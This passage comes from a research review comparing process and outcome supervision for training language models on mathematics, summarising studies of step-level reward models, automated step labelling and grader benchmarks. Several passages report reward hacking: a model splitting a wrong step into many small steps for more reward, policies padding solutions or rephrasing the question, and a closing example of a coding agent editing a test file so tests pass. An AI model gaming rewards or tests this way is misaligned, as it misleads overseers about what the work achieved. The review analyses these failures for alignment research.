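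Even so, the final check addresses a problem that splitting leaves open. Zheng and colleagues note that a system can complete every subtask and still fail to deliver what the user asked for, for instance by missing a formatting requirement in the original request. A checker that sees only one subtask can't detect this. They therefore judge the finished product as a whole, which is possible for a report that someone can read the same day but not for a policy whose effects take decades to appear.

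## Controlled comparisons on mathematics problems

Zheng and colleagues changed how a model works through a task, but not how it learns. To compare process and outcome supervision directly, researchers have to train models both ways on the same task. They often use mathematics problems because a program can check the final answer and a person can check each line of the working.

### DeepMind's comparison on school problems

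In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared process-based and outcome-based supervision on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They used a language model with 70 billion parameters and kept 1,319 problems for testing.

For the outcome-based version, the researchers showed the model five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 training problems. They trained it on the solutions that reached the right answer, then repeated this for several rounds. For the process-based version, they trained the model to imitate complete solutions written by people, which gave it an example of every step.

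They also trained two reward models. They trained the ORM on the final answers of the model's own solutions, and the PRM on human annotations of 1,560 solutions, which labeled 9,856 steps. In testing, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and they selected either the most common answer or one chosen with the help of a reward model.

Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correct answers whose working contains at least one wrong step. Annotators estimated trace error from 200 correct answers per system.

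| Training | How the system chose a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Five examples, then reinforcement learning with the ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
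| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning with the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning with the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Without a reward model, the two kinds of training led to almost the same final-answer error. The difference is about 16 test problems and may be due to chance. Training on final answers also required people to supply only one to four tokens per problem instead of hundreds.

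But the model trained on final answers more often got the right answer by wrong steps. The size of this gap is uncertain because annotators often disagreed. If a mistake counts only when both annotators saw it, the trace error is 7.9% for this model and 4.8% for the other. If one annotator is enough, the figures are 31.7% and 18.0%.

One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the right answer, 12. Uesato and colleagues picked this as an especially bad example. The model may well have done the right calculation, but a student couldn't learn from the explanation, and checking the final answer doesn't reward writing a better one.

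### A reward model that learned more than its labels

The ORM removed much of the difference in trace error, although it was trained only on final answers. When Uesato and colleagues used it for reinforcement learning, starting from the model given five worked examples, trace error fell to 5.5% without any human step labels.

Uesato and colleagues found an explanation when they compared the ORM's predictions with both kinds of label. The predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels the ORM had trained on only 77% of the time. To predict the outcome label of a correct early step, the ORM would also have to predict any later mistake. The researchers suspect that learning to recognise correct steps was easier. They warn that this may not happen in other subjects, because it depends on wrong steps rarely leading to right answers.

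The system with the lowest final-answer error, 12.7%, also had the lowest trace error, 3.4%. It used both human solutions and a reward model trained on final-answer correctness, so its low error rates can't be attributed to either kind of supervision alone.

The last system in the table is the closest to the short-horizon training that Ought proposed. It treated every step as its own episode. The model wrote 96 candidates for the next line, the PRM picked one, and the model continued from there. The model then trained on the chosen lines, and no credit flowed back from later lines to earlier ones. It got the final answer wrong on about three more test problems than the best system, and its trace error was higher by less than one solution in 200. The short horizon therefore seems to have increased error very little.

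This is what we would expect from Dietterich's work when each step has one correct result, as a line of arithmetic usually does. The step labels also contained some information about what came next, because annotators had a reference solution and marked a step as a mistake if the model would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. Uesato and colleagues also had so few annotated solutions that they started the PRM as a copy of the ORM.

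The two systems differed more when they answered in one attempt, without a reward model to choose among 96 solutions. The model trained with the ORM got 31.2% of the problems wrong, and the model trained with the PRM got 34.4% wrong. So the near-tie comes partly from choosing among many solutions.

Reward models also let the systems skip some problems. For the system trained on human solutions and using the PRM, final-answer error fell from 14.1% to 2.7% when it skipped the 30% of problems where the PRM was least confident. Skipping reduced error by a factor of about five for systems trained on human solutions, but only about three for the model trained on final answers. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a reward model's confidence is more reliable when wrong steps are rarer, though they didn't test this.

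### OpenAI's 800,000 step labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI repeated the comparison of reward models using far more human feedback. They used versions of GPT-4 and MATH, a harder collection of competition problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

Human labellers marked the steps in each solution as positive, neutral or negative, stopping at the first negative one. They knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution. To get more from each label, the researchers mostly showed them solutions that the current PRM rated highly but whose final answer was wrong. The PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each of these solutions, so the labels would correct it.

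The PRM estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 99% give a score of about 0.90, but if one drops to 50%, the score falls to about 0.46. To test the reward models, Lightman and colleagues generated up to 1,860 solutions per problem, used each reward model to select one, and checked the selected solution's final answer.

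With the PRM choosing, the system solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. The ORM did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and the PRM did much better than both. Its lead also grew as the number of solutions increased. Lightman and colleagues then tried questions from recent exams, which the model could not have seen in its original training, with 100 solutions per question:

| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Most common answer |
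|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (competitions) | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The PRM scored highest on every exam, while the ORM scored lower than simple voting on all three AP exams. These results make it unlikely that the PRM did well on MATH only because GPT-4 had memorised some of the problems.

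However, the large reward models were trained on different solutions. The ORM's training set was about ten times as large as the PRM's, which consisted mostly of carefully chosen wrong solutions. Checking final answers also gives a good label to a solution that reaches the right answer by wrong steps. Either the different training sets or these labels could have affected the result.

To separate these causes, Lightman and colleagues trained much smaller reward models, using their large PRM in place of human labellers. They trained three sets of small models on the same solutions. The first set was trained with the large PRM's label for each step, the second with its label for the whole solution, and the third with only a check of the final answer.

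Models trained on step labels did best at every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM worked better than labels from checking final answers, so solutions with right answers but wrong working did harm the ordinary ORM. Step labels still beat the PRM's whole-solution labels, which suggests that knowing where the first mistake is helps by itself. The evidence is good because only the labels differed, and the final test used real answers rather than the large PRM's judgments.

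In the same small-scale set-up, labelling convincing wrong solutions made each label about 2.6 times as useful as labelling solutions chosen at random. Lightman and colleagues also tried retraining the model that chose the solutions as labelling progressed, but this was unstable for reasons they could not find.

They point out that labeling steps need not take people more work than judging whole solutions. Without an answer key, a person checking a solution has to look for its first mistake, and once they find it, they can label the steps too. On MATH, though, a program can check the answer with almost no computation.

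Their early labelling also ran into a version of Byrnes's problem. Labellers rated several candidates for the next step, and the solution continued from one they had approved. The solutions often got stuck in long series of reasonable steps that made little progress. Lightman and colleagues solved this by having the model write whole solutions before anyone labelled them, so labellers could find mistakes without having to guide the solution towards an answer.

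### Why the two studies seem to disagree

DeepMind found little difference in final-answer error, while OpenAI found a large advantage for process supervision. The results differ partly because the two studies emphasised different comparisons. DeepMind's error rates of 23.5% and 22.3% come from two ways of training the model that writes the solutions, whereas OpenAI compared only reward models that choose among finished solutions. DeepMind's comparable error rates are 14.8% with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM, a difference in the same direction as OpenAI's but too small to mean much.

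Lightman and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to the amount of feedback. DeepMind's ORM could learn from roughly 680,000 solutions (96 for each of about 7,100 problems), while its PRM had human labels for 1,560. OpenAI's PRM had labels for 75,000. In OpenAI's small-scale experiment, a little process supervision also performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, but process supervision did better when both had the same number of solutions.

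A stronger base model is a less likely explanation, because OpenAI's small models showed the same advantage though they were pretrained with roughly 200 times less compute. Problem difficulty may matter more, because when most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake, marking another one wrong gives a reward model very little information. All of OpenAI's problems were harder than GSM8K, so its experiments don't measure how much of the advantage would remain on easy ones.

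Lightman and colleagues conclude that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that a safer method also performs better. Their evidence supports this only when a reward model is used to choose among solutions. They did not use either reward model to train the model that generates the solutions, and they did not measure trace error in the solutions their PRM chose. Training can exploit a reward model's errors more than selection can, because the policy can learn to write steps that the reward model overrates.

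### Step rewards during reinforcement learning

The scores in both studies are now out of date. OpenAI's 500 test problems became a standard test, MATH-500. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on final answers alone, and it solved 88.5% of these problems in a single attempt. GPT-4 had solved 78.2% with a PRM and up to 1,860 attempts. The newer model solved 82.5% even before this training, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of supervision is better.

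Rewarding checkable final answers has since become a standard way to train models to reason, and frontier developers use it. A common method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which gives every token in an attempt equal credit, as in the earlier example with eight attempts. If all the attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. In 2026, several teams tested whether feedback on individual steps improves on this.

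The clearest gain came in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), which trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K. The process reward was the fraction of a solution's calculations that matched a worked reference solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps. The model solved 63.7% of the test problems after training on this reward and 53.8% after training on final answers.

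Palandye and colleagues describe the process-trained model's reasoning as more valid, but their measurements don't support this. In a sample of 45 problems, 22% of its solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained model and 56% before training. The process-trained model also wrote more unnecessary steps and contradicted itself more often. Training on a mixture of 90% process reward and 10% outcome reward did better, with 61.1% of answers right and 60% of the sampled solutions well formed. Each figure comes from a single training run, so even the ten-point gain in accuracy is only suggestive.

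The reward was also a single number for the whole solution, so the experiment did not test whether giving steps different amounts of credit helps. The experiment required a reference calculation for every step. Without these calculations, a developer needs a process reward model (PRM), and a policy can exploit the PRM's mistakes.

Liu and colleagues tested two ways of using an existing PRM with 7 billion parameters. In the simple version, they averaged its scores for all the steps and mixed this average with the reward for a right answer. In their own version, they used it only on wrong solutions, to find the first mistake. Steps before the mistake got half the reward of a right answer, and the rest got none. These are the average scores on eight sets of competition and university-level problems:

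| | 4B base model | 8B base model | 4B instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.2% | 16.8% | 37.1% |
| Final answers only (GRPO) | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Final answers and average step score | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Final answers and first mistake | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

Adding the average step score made every model worse than training on final answers alone. *PRPO* (2026) reports that averaged step scores usually do worse than GRPO on recent problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. According to *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one reason is that a PRM may give high scores to solutions that are fluent but wrong. Both papers report better results from adjusting the step scores using the final answer, for instance by comparing wrong solutions only with each other.

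Finding the first mistake is a narrower task, and researchers can test a PRM on it in advance. Even so, the first version of Liu and colleagues' method led to reward hacking. The model had to number its steps, and it learned to split a large step containing a mistake into many small ones, so that more of its text came before the mistake and was rewarded. Liu and colleagues fixed this by not rewarding the last stretch of text before the mistake.

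### Problems the model almost never solves

According to the theory, process supervision has its greatest advantage on problems that the learner almost never solves. Liu and colleagues looked for signs of this in 3,000 wrong solutions and found that 88% began with at least one correct step, for which GRPO gives no credit. On average, the first mistake came about a third of the way through.

They also tested the model on 30 AIME problems, with 32 attempts at each. For eight of the problems, all 32 attempts failed, but the model succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. The number of extra attempts makes this result less impressive. The model made 32 new attempts from each opening, or up to 1,024 more per problem, and some might have succeeded from scratch.

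Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, used step rewards only for these hard cases. Their training was ordinary GRPO unless every attempt at a problem failed, in which case a PRM scored the steps. They started from the same model each time and compared several PRMs:

| | Average on six tests | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 59.2% | 23.3% |
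| Final answers only (GRPO) | 63.0% | 23.3% |
| With a PRM trained on human step labels | 59.0% | 16.7% |
| With their own PRM | 65.4% | 38.9% |

Using the PRM trained on human step labels from a random fifth of PRM800K eliminated the entire benefit of reinforcement learning. Gan and colleagues trained their own PRM on the same labels and on the final answers of many more solutions. When they trained it on only one source, the resulting models averaged 59.8% with step labels and 61.6% with final answers, both below GRPO. Combining the two sources worked better than using either alone.

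The whole improvement over GRPO comes from AIME, the hardest of the tests for this model. The average on the other five is slightly lower than with GRPO. This fits the theory that step feedback helps most where successes are rare, but one small set of competition problems is not much evidence.

Training on human step labels also worked less well than in 2023 for choosing among finished solutions. When six more recent models wrote the solutions, the PRM trained on human labels chose a correct answer 69.1% of the time on average, compared with 73.9% for a model trained on final answers. The advantage OpenAI found can therefore disappear when the training data or the models change. The result doesn't contradict OpenAI's experiment, because the human-labelled set was much smaller here and its solutions came from an older model.

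### Counting the cost

Step feedback can also take computing power that a developer could have spent on more training. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these two uses in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, with 1,668 runs on six models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They wrote down their main predictions before each study.

The step reward they studied is the advantage defined earlier, so the experiment tests finer credit assignment without any judgement of the steps. They estimated the advantage by cutting each solution at five points and running four roll-outs from each point.

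With this reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 1.5 points higher than with GRPO after the same number of training updates. But the roll-outs accounted for 91% of the text the model generated. When both methods generated the same amount of text, GRPO made 584 updates, while the step-reward method made only 50 and finished 14.3 points behind. Generating text takes less compute than training on it, so a comparison by training time is fairer. By that measure, the step-reward method was still 7.8 points behind.

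Singh and colleagues then tried to reduce the computation the method needed. With one roll-out per cut instead of four, it scored 2.2 points lower than GRPO stopped at the same training time. In another study, they gave four versions as much time as GRPO needed to use its full budget, and all four scored lower than GRPO, the best two by 1.1 points. They also replaced the roll-outs with a small model that predicts the value of each point. One version scored 0.7 points higher than GRPO with the same amount of text, but 0.7 points lower with the same training time.

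In a separate test, a model trained with a large weight on the step reward scored 12.4 points lower than one trained with GRPO, even with equal numbers of updates. Singh and colleagues had checked that each update pointed in almost the same direction as an independent estimate of how to improve accuracy, and the updates continued to do so while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. They think the model may have over-optimised the reward. If so, a step reward can look accurate in tests and still harm training when a developer relies on it too much.

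Most of these solutions were no longer than 380 or 768 tokens, so there was little credit to assign. The results may differ for an agent that writes 131,000 tokens, where equal credit is much cruder. They also apply less to a PRM that scores a finished solution in one pass. Liu and colleagues' PRM made each training step take only about 1.1 times as long, although the PRM itself had to be trained first.

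Singh and colleagues raised the accuracy of their smallest model by 1.9 points by doubling GRPO's learning rate, about as much as Liu and colleagues gained from finding the first mistake. The models and tests were different, so this doesn't show that Liu and colleagues' gain would disappear with a better-tuned baseline. But a gain of one or two points is weak evidence for any method until someone has also tried to improve the baseline.

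### How far mathematics is a guide

Uesato and colleagues expect process-based and outcome-based feedback to agree more in mathematics than elsewhere, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Rewarding correct answers therefore mostly rewards correct steps too. But if an assistant can raise its ratings by manipulating users, outcome-based feedback could encourage steps that a supervisor would reject. A tie between the two methods on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence that they would perform equally well on such a task.

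Even in mathematics, a right answer doesn't always mean that every step was right. DeepMind's study found some right answers with wrong working. As models learn to notice and fix their own mistakes, more solutions also contain a wrong step but correct it before reaching the right answer. PRM800K's labels stop at the first mistake, so they don't show how a solution recovers. Gan and colleagues' PRM estimates both the chance that a step introduces a mistake and the chance that it repairs an earlier one. When they removed the second estimate, the average after reinforcement learning fell from 65.4% to 63.2%.

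Mathematics problems also give a model little to tamper with, because it can't change which answer is correct. These experiments therefore can't test whether process supervision stops a model from corrupting the way its results are measured. The clearest reward hacking in these experiments was splitting one step into many, which exploited a process reward.

These comparisons don't test how well people judge steps when nobody knows the result. DeepMind's annotators had a reference solution, OpenAI's labellers knew the final answer, and Palandye and colleagues' program compared calculations with an answer key. A person supervising an institution's plans for the next thirty years would have to judge each step without any of these.

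## Step labels made by machine, and how well step graders work

Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM on 800,000 labels that people gave to individual steps. Few developers can pay for that in every subject. The labels also go out of date, because they describe the mistakes GPT-4 made in 2023 and other models make different ones. Several teams have therefore tried using programs to label steps. Most of their methods start from the known final answer, so they use the same information as outcome supervision to produce feedback on each step.

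### Labelling a step by what comes after it

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) counts a step as good if it could lead to the correct answer. To label a step, a model called the completer finishes the solution from that point several times, and a program checks the answers. If 3 of 8 attempts are right, the step gets a soft label of 0.375, the share that succeeded. Its hard label is "good", because one success is enough.

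Hard labels can mark sound steps as bad and wrong steps as good, and using more roll-outs reduces the first error but increases the second. Suppose a step is sound, but the problem is so difficult that the completer succeeds from there only 10% of the time. All eight roll-outs then fail in 43% of cases (0.9⁸), and the step gets the label "bad". With 32 roll-outs, this happens in only 3% of cases. Now suppose a step is wrong, but the completer still reaches the right answer from it 5% of the time. The chance of at least one success, which is enough for the label "good", is 34% with 8 roll-outs and 81% with 32.

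Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they labelled 160 steps by hand. Hard labels matched theirs 86% of the time with four roll-outs per step, but agreement fell with more roll-outs. Soft labels kept improving, though PRMs trained on either type performed about equally well. Agreement may be lower than 86% on new problems, because completers gave noticeably worse labels for questions they had not trained on.

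The resulting PRM was still useful. When it chose among 256 solutions by LLaMA2-70B for each problem in MATH-500, it was right 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for the most common answer. Wang and colleagues also used the PRM for reinforcement learning. Rewarding a 7-billion-parameter model after each step raised its MATH score from 28.6% to 33.0%, while rewarding it at the end with an ORM raised the score to 31.3%.

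Running eight roll-outs from every step takes a lot of compute. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of roll-outs with OmegaPRM, a method that looks for the first mistake by binary search. In a wrong solution with 16 steps, it first runs roll-outs from step 8. If any of them succeeds, it assumes that the mistake comes later and tries step 12. If none does, it tries step 4. Four rounds are enough, so the search takes 32 roll-outs instead of 128.

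OmegaPRM also keeps the roll-outs and searches the wrong ones in turn for mistakes, prioritizing those that went wrong from a promising position. With the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues produced 15 million labels this way, compared with 200,000 by the older method. They used 1.5 million of the 15 million.

A wrong label does more harm when the search works by halving. If the first eight steps are sound but all eight roll-outs from that point happen to fail, the search continues in the wrong half and never returns to the other. Luo and colleagues left out questions that were too hard or too easy for the model, which makes such errors rarer but also leaves the grader with no examples from the hardest problems.

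The OmegaPRM paper reports that Gemini Pro's score on MATH-500 rose from 51% to 69.4%. Most of the gain came from voting, since choosing the most common of 64 answers raised the score to 67.2%. Weighting the votes by the scores of a PRM trained with OmegaPRM added the other 2.2 points. A PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K added 0.4 points over plain voting, and one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels added nothing.

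### A chance of success instead of a correct step

A roll-out label estimates how likely the completer is to succeed from a given point, not whether the step is correct, so a correct step can get a low label and an incorrect step a high one.

In the Game of 24, a player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). A player who starts with 13 + 10 = 23 has made no arithmetic mistake, but can no longer reach 24. A supervisor who checks only correctness would approve this step, but every roll-out from it would fail. In DeepMind's face-mask problem, by contrast, a model wrote that there are two days in a day and still reached the right answer. Roll-outs from that line could easily succeed, so the incorrect step could get a good label.

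Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that the chance of success is the better guide for choosing the next step, and prove that developers can estimate it without roll-outs. Suppose a model learns to predict, from each point in a solution, whether the final answer will be right. If 3 of the 8 training solutions that pass through a point end correctly, the prediction with the smallest squared error there is 0.375. An ORM that scores unfinished solutions therefore estimates the same thing as a soft roll-out label. Roll-outs only make the estimate more precise, because they try each point eight times, while an ORM's training data usually contain one attempt.

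In their experiment on the Game of 24, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 11% of the time by itself and 78.7% of the time when predictions of this kind guided its steps. Such predictions answer part of Byrnes's objection about sensible steps that get nowhere, since a useless step gets a low score. But they depend on results that someone must be able to check.

### Rewarding progress

If a score measures the chance of success, a step can score well just because the position before it was already good. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) instead rewards the change in that chance, which is the advantage defined earlier, and calls a model that predicts this change a process advantage verifier.

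They add that the roll-outs should come from a different policy, the prover, and not from the model in training. Standard reinforcement learning already credits each step, on average, with the model's own advantage, so adding the same quantity as a bonus gives no new information. The prover also has to be of middling strength. Suppose a step raises the model's own chance of success from 10% to 20%, and the prover is the same model with several attempts, of which it keeps a correct one if there is any:

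| Prover | Success before the step | Success after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10% | 20% | +10 points |
| Best of 4 | 34% | 59% | +25 points |
| Best of 32 | 97% | 99.9% | +3 points |

The best-of-32 prover succeeds from almost anywhere, so its success rate is nearly the same after a good step as after a useless one. A prover that almost never succeeds has the same problem. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments, a best-of-4 prover worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32 when the verifier guided a search, and a 27-billion-parameter model gained more from a 9-billion-parameter prover than from acting as its own prover.

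They found that searching with these verifiers was over 8% more accurate than choosing among finished solutions with an ORM. In reinforcement learning, training with both the progress reward and the outcome reward raised accuracy by about 7 points over the outcome reward alone, and reached the same accuracy in roughly a sixth of the training iterations. The iteration count excludes the roll-outs needed to train the verifier. Earlier machine-made step rewards had improved on ORMs by only 1 or 2 points.

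Setlur and colleagues say they want step rewards to help the model reach the right final answer. They argue that a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it finds the answer, and that rewarding steps for correctness would discourage this. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted nearly the opposite, a system whose steps people could trust without seeing the result.

Implicit process rewards avoid roll-outs. The grader is a language model, and its score for a solution depends on how much more likely it is than a reference model to write that text. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so the score can be divided into a score for each step. If the three steps of a solution are 1.5, 0.2 and 0.9 times as likely under the grader as under the reference model, the whole solution is 0.27 times as likely, mostly because of the middle step.

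But training corrects only the total, and many ways of dividing it fit the same results. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained such a grader on 197,000 solutions. It scored 41.5 out of 100 on a test of finding mistakes, a poor result compared with the other graders they tested.

### How to test a grader

For years, researchers tested graders mainly through best-of-N selection, in which the grader chooses among finished solutions and the chosen answer is checked. ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions from primary-school to olympiad level, tests graders more directly. The grader must identify the first wrong step or indicate that there is none. The grader's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a grader that marks every solution as correct gets zero.

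PRMBench uses finer categories. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, it labels steps with types of error in three groups: simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. A language model inserts the errors and people check them. Inserted errors make it easy to test one weakness at a time, but they may be easier or harder to notice than the errors a model makes when trying to answer correctly.

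Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used both best-of-N selection and ProcessBench to compare ways of labelling steps. The team, at Alibaba's Qwen laboratory, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of labels. Roll-outs and a larger language model each labelled the same 860,000 solutions, and the human labels came from PRM800K:

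| Source of labels | Solutions | ProcessBench score | Right answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll-outs | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Another model's judgement | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People's judgement | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| No grader, most common answer | – | – | 66.2% |

Human labels were best for finding mistakes, even though there were fewer of them and they covered only one collection of problems. On olympiad problems, the scores were 50.7 for human labels and 19.4 for roll-outs. Roll-outs did better only on the easy GSM8K problems, plausibly because a completer rarely fails on an easy problem unless the step was wrong.

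Best-of-8 selection ranks the three in the reverse order. Their scores differ by about a point, so the order may not mean much, but the test clearly fails to show a large difference in their ability to find mistakes. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to models often reaching right answers by wrong steps, and more often on harder problems. A grader that detects the wrong steps may reject such a solution and lose a point that it would have gained by missing them.

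The test used 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer but contain a wrong step. Averaged over four problem sets, the grader trained on human labels found the mistake 38.2% of the time, while the same model trained on Math-Shepherd's data found it 3.8% of the time. None of the openly available graders from other teams reached 30%. Several of them gave more than 40% of solutions their lowest score at the last step, where the final answer usually is. These graders had become close to outcome reward models (ORMs), a change that best-of-N selection encourages.

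How to combine a grader's step scores also depends on the labels it was trained on. Multiplying the scores makes sense if each is the probability that a step is correct, but not if each is a chance of success. Suppose chance-of-success scores are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 for a solution that gradually solves a hard problem, and 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 for another. The products are 0.09 and 0.11, so multiplication picks the second solution, although the first is more likely to be right judging by the last scores, 1.0 and 0.5. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last score worked best for graders trained on roll-outs and worst for the others.

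To remove bad labels, they kept a solution only if the roll-outs and the judging model placed the first mistake at the same step. About 40% of solutions passed, and a grader trained on those did as well as one trained on all the judging model's labels. Training on a larger set filtered this way produced a 7-billion-parameter PRM that scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and a 72-billion-parameter one that scored 78.3. The larger PRM was only slightly better at choosing answers than an ORM of the same size, picking a right answer 69.3% of the time compared with 68.9%.

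By September 2026, the best graders wrote out their reasoning before they judged a step. Fan and colleagues compared these with older ones on ProcessBench:

| Grader | Source of its step judgements | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Prompting only | 87.9 |
| TIPS, 4 billion parameters | Training on final answers | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Prompting only | 79.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Prompting only | 79.3 |
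| Qwen PRM, 72 billion parameters | Roll-outs and a model's judgements | 78.3 |
| Qwen 7B trained on PRM800K | People's judgements | 56.5 |
| Qwen 7B trained on Math-Shepherd | Roll-outs | 28.9 |

The top score, 87.9, belongs to a reasoning model from 2024, and the table leaves out many current models, so higher scores are probably possible.

In TIPS, Fan and colleagues' own method, the grader reads a solution, reasons about it, labels every step and then judges whether the final answer is right. Training rewards only the final judgement but gives every token equal credit, so it encourages the grader to check steps carefully if this helps it judge the answer. Training on 3,200 solutions without step labels raised a small model's score from 60.3 to 85.2. DeepMind's ORM had likewise learned to recognise correct steps to some extent.

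The method depends on wrong steps leading to wrong answers. Fan and colleagues prove a bound showing that the less the result depends on whether the steps are correct, the less the grader's reasoning has to reveal about the steps. Their tests on agents, which use tools and talk to users over several turns, are consistent with this. Agents are also where step feedback is most needed. After training, the same model found the first error in these tests 49.1% of the time, up from 43.7%. A slightly larger model improved on average but got worse on one of the four sets of tasks.

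### Training against a grader

When a policy trains against a step grader, what it learns depends heavily on how the step scores are combined into a reward. Suppose each score lies between 0 and 1 and training maximises their sum. Five useful steps at 0.9 total 4.5, while ten steps of padding at 0.8 total 8, so the policy learns to pad. If the reward is the lowest score instead, the useful solution gets 0.9 and the padding gets 0.8, and extra steps cannot make up for a bad one. However, the policy can then raise its reward by leaving out any step the grader might score low.

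When Setlur and colleagues used a strong prover's chance of success as the reward for each step, the policy learned an extreme form of padding: it did nothing but rephrase the question. A strong prover can still solve a restated problem, so every restatement earned a high reward. With a reward for progress, a restatement would earn about zero.

*Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023) found that training against a PRM improved accuracy on GSM8K but reduced it on the harder MATH problems, and that the results depended heavily on how the scores were combined. Training can still fail when the scores are not summed. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the product of the Qwen PRM's scores, which padding cannot raise. Its average accuracy on six tests was less than half of what training on final answers achieved. Its solutions were tidy, numbered and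 wordy, but contained basic errors. The PRM's scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder problems, where many correct solutions also got low scores.

Their remedy is a gate like the one in Gan and colleagues' training, which lets the PRM's step scores count only when every attempt at a problem fails. These are the averages over the six tests, worked out from the separate results:

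| Reward for the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Final answers only (a corrected version of GRPO) | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, with the gate | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step rewards, without the gate | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The gate makes by far the biggest difference. With it, even the reward that had ruined the model does slightly better than GRPO. VeriGate's more careful step rewards add about a point, and the corrected version of GRPO comes within about a point of VeriGate without using a PRM.

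Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements of 20% for this model and 12% for a larger one with 7 billion parameters. These figures average the relative change on each test. The average gains in accuracy are about 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. Most of the 12% comes from AIME, where the larger model went from solving two problems to solving three (6.67% to 10%).

They also prove that VeriGate's updates don't change if the policy finds a trick that raises all its rewards for a problem by the same amount. In this proof, a step's reward is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. A trick that adds 0.1 to every score would therefore add 1.0 to the first step's reward in a ten-step solution, but only 0.1 to the last step's. The proof doesn't cover that case, and a bonus that grows with the number of remaining steps could again encourage padding.

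Graders can also become too weak for the policy they helped train. After Wang and colleagues used their PRM to train a policy with reinforcement learning, selecting answers with the PRM gave 41.1% accuracy on MATH-500, while simple voting gave 42.3%. Before that training, the PRM had done better than voting. Wang and colleagues suggest alternating between training the grader and training the policy.

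### Results that return through the labels

For mathematics, it matters little whether a good label means "correct" or "likely to succeed", as long as the label helps the model find answers. The distinction matters much more for the argument that process supervision removes the incentive to game a measure of results.

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug, and a program counts the task as done when all tests pass. From the starting point, the completer succeeds 30% of the time. The agent's next step is to edit the test file so that every test passes. A person who read the edit would reject it, but all roll-outs from there succeed, so the step gets a soft label of 1.0, a hard label of "good" and an advantage of +0.7. A one-step optimisation horizon doesn't prevent this, because the reward for tampering is already in the label.

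Process advantage verifiers and implicit rewards have the same problem, since they also learn from results. TIPS has it too if its training data counts tampering as success, because the grader is then rewarded for predicting that a tampered solution will pass.

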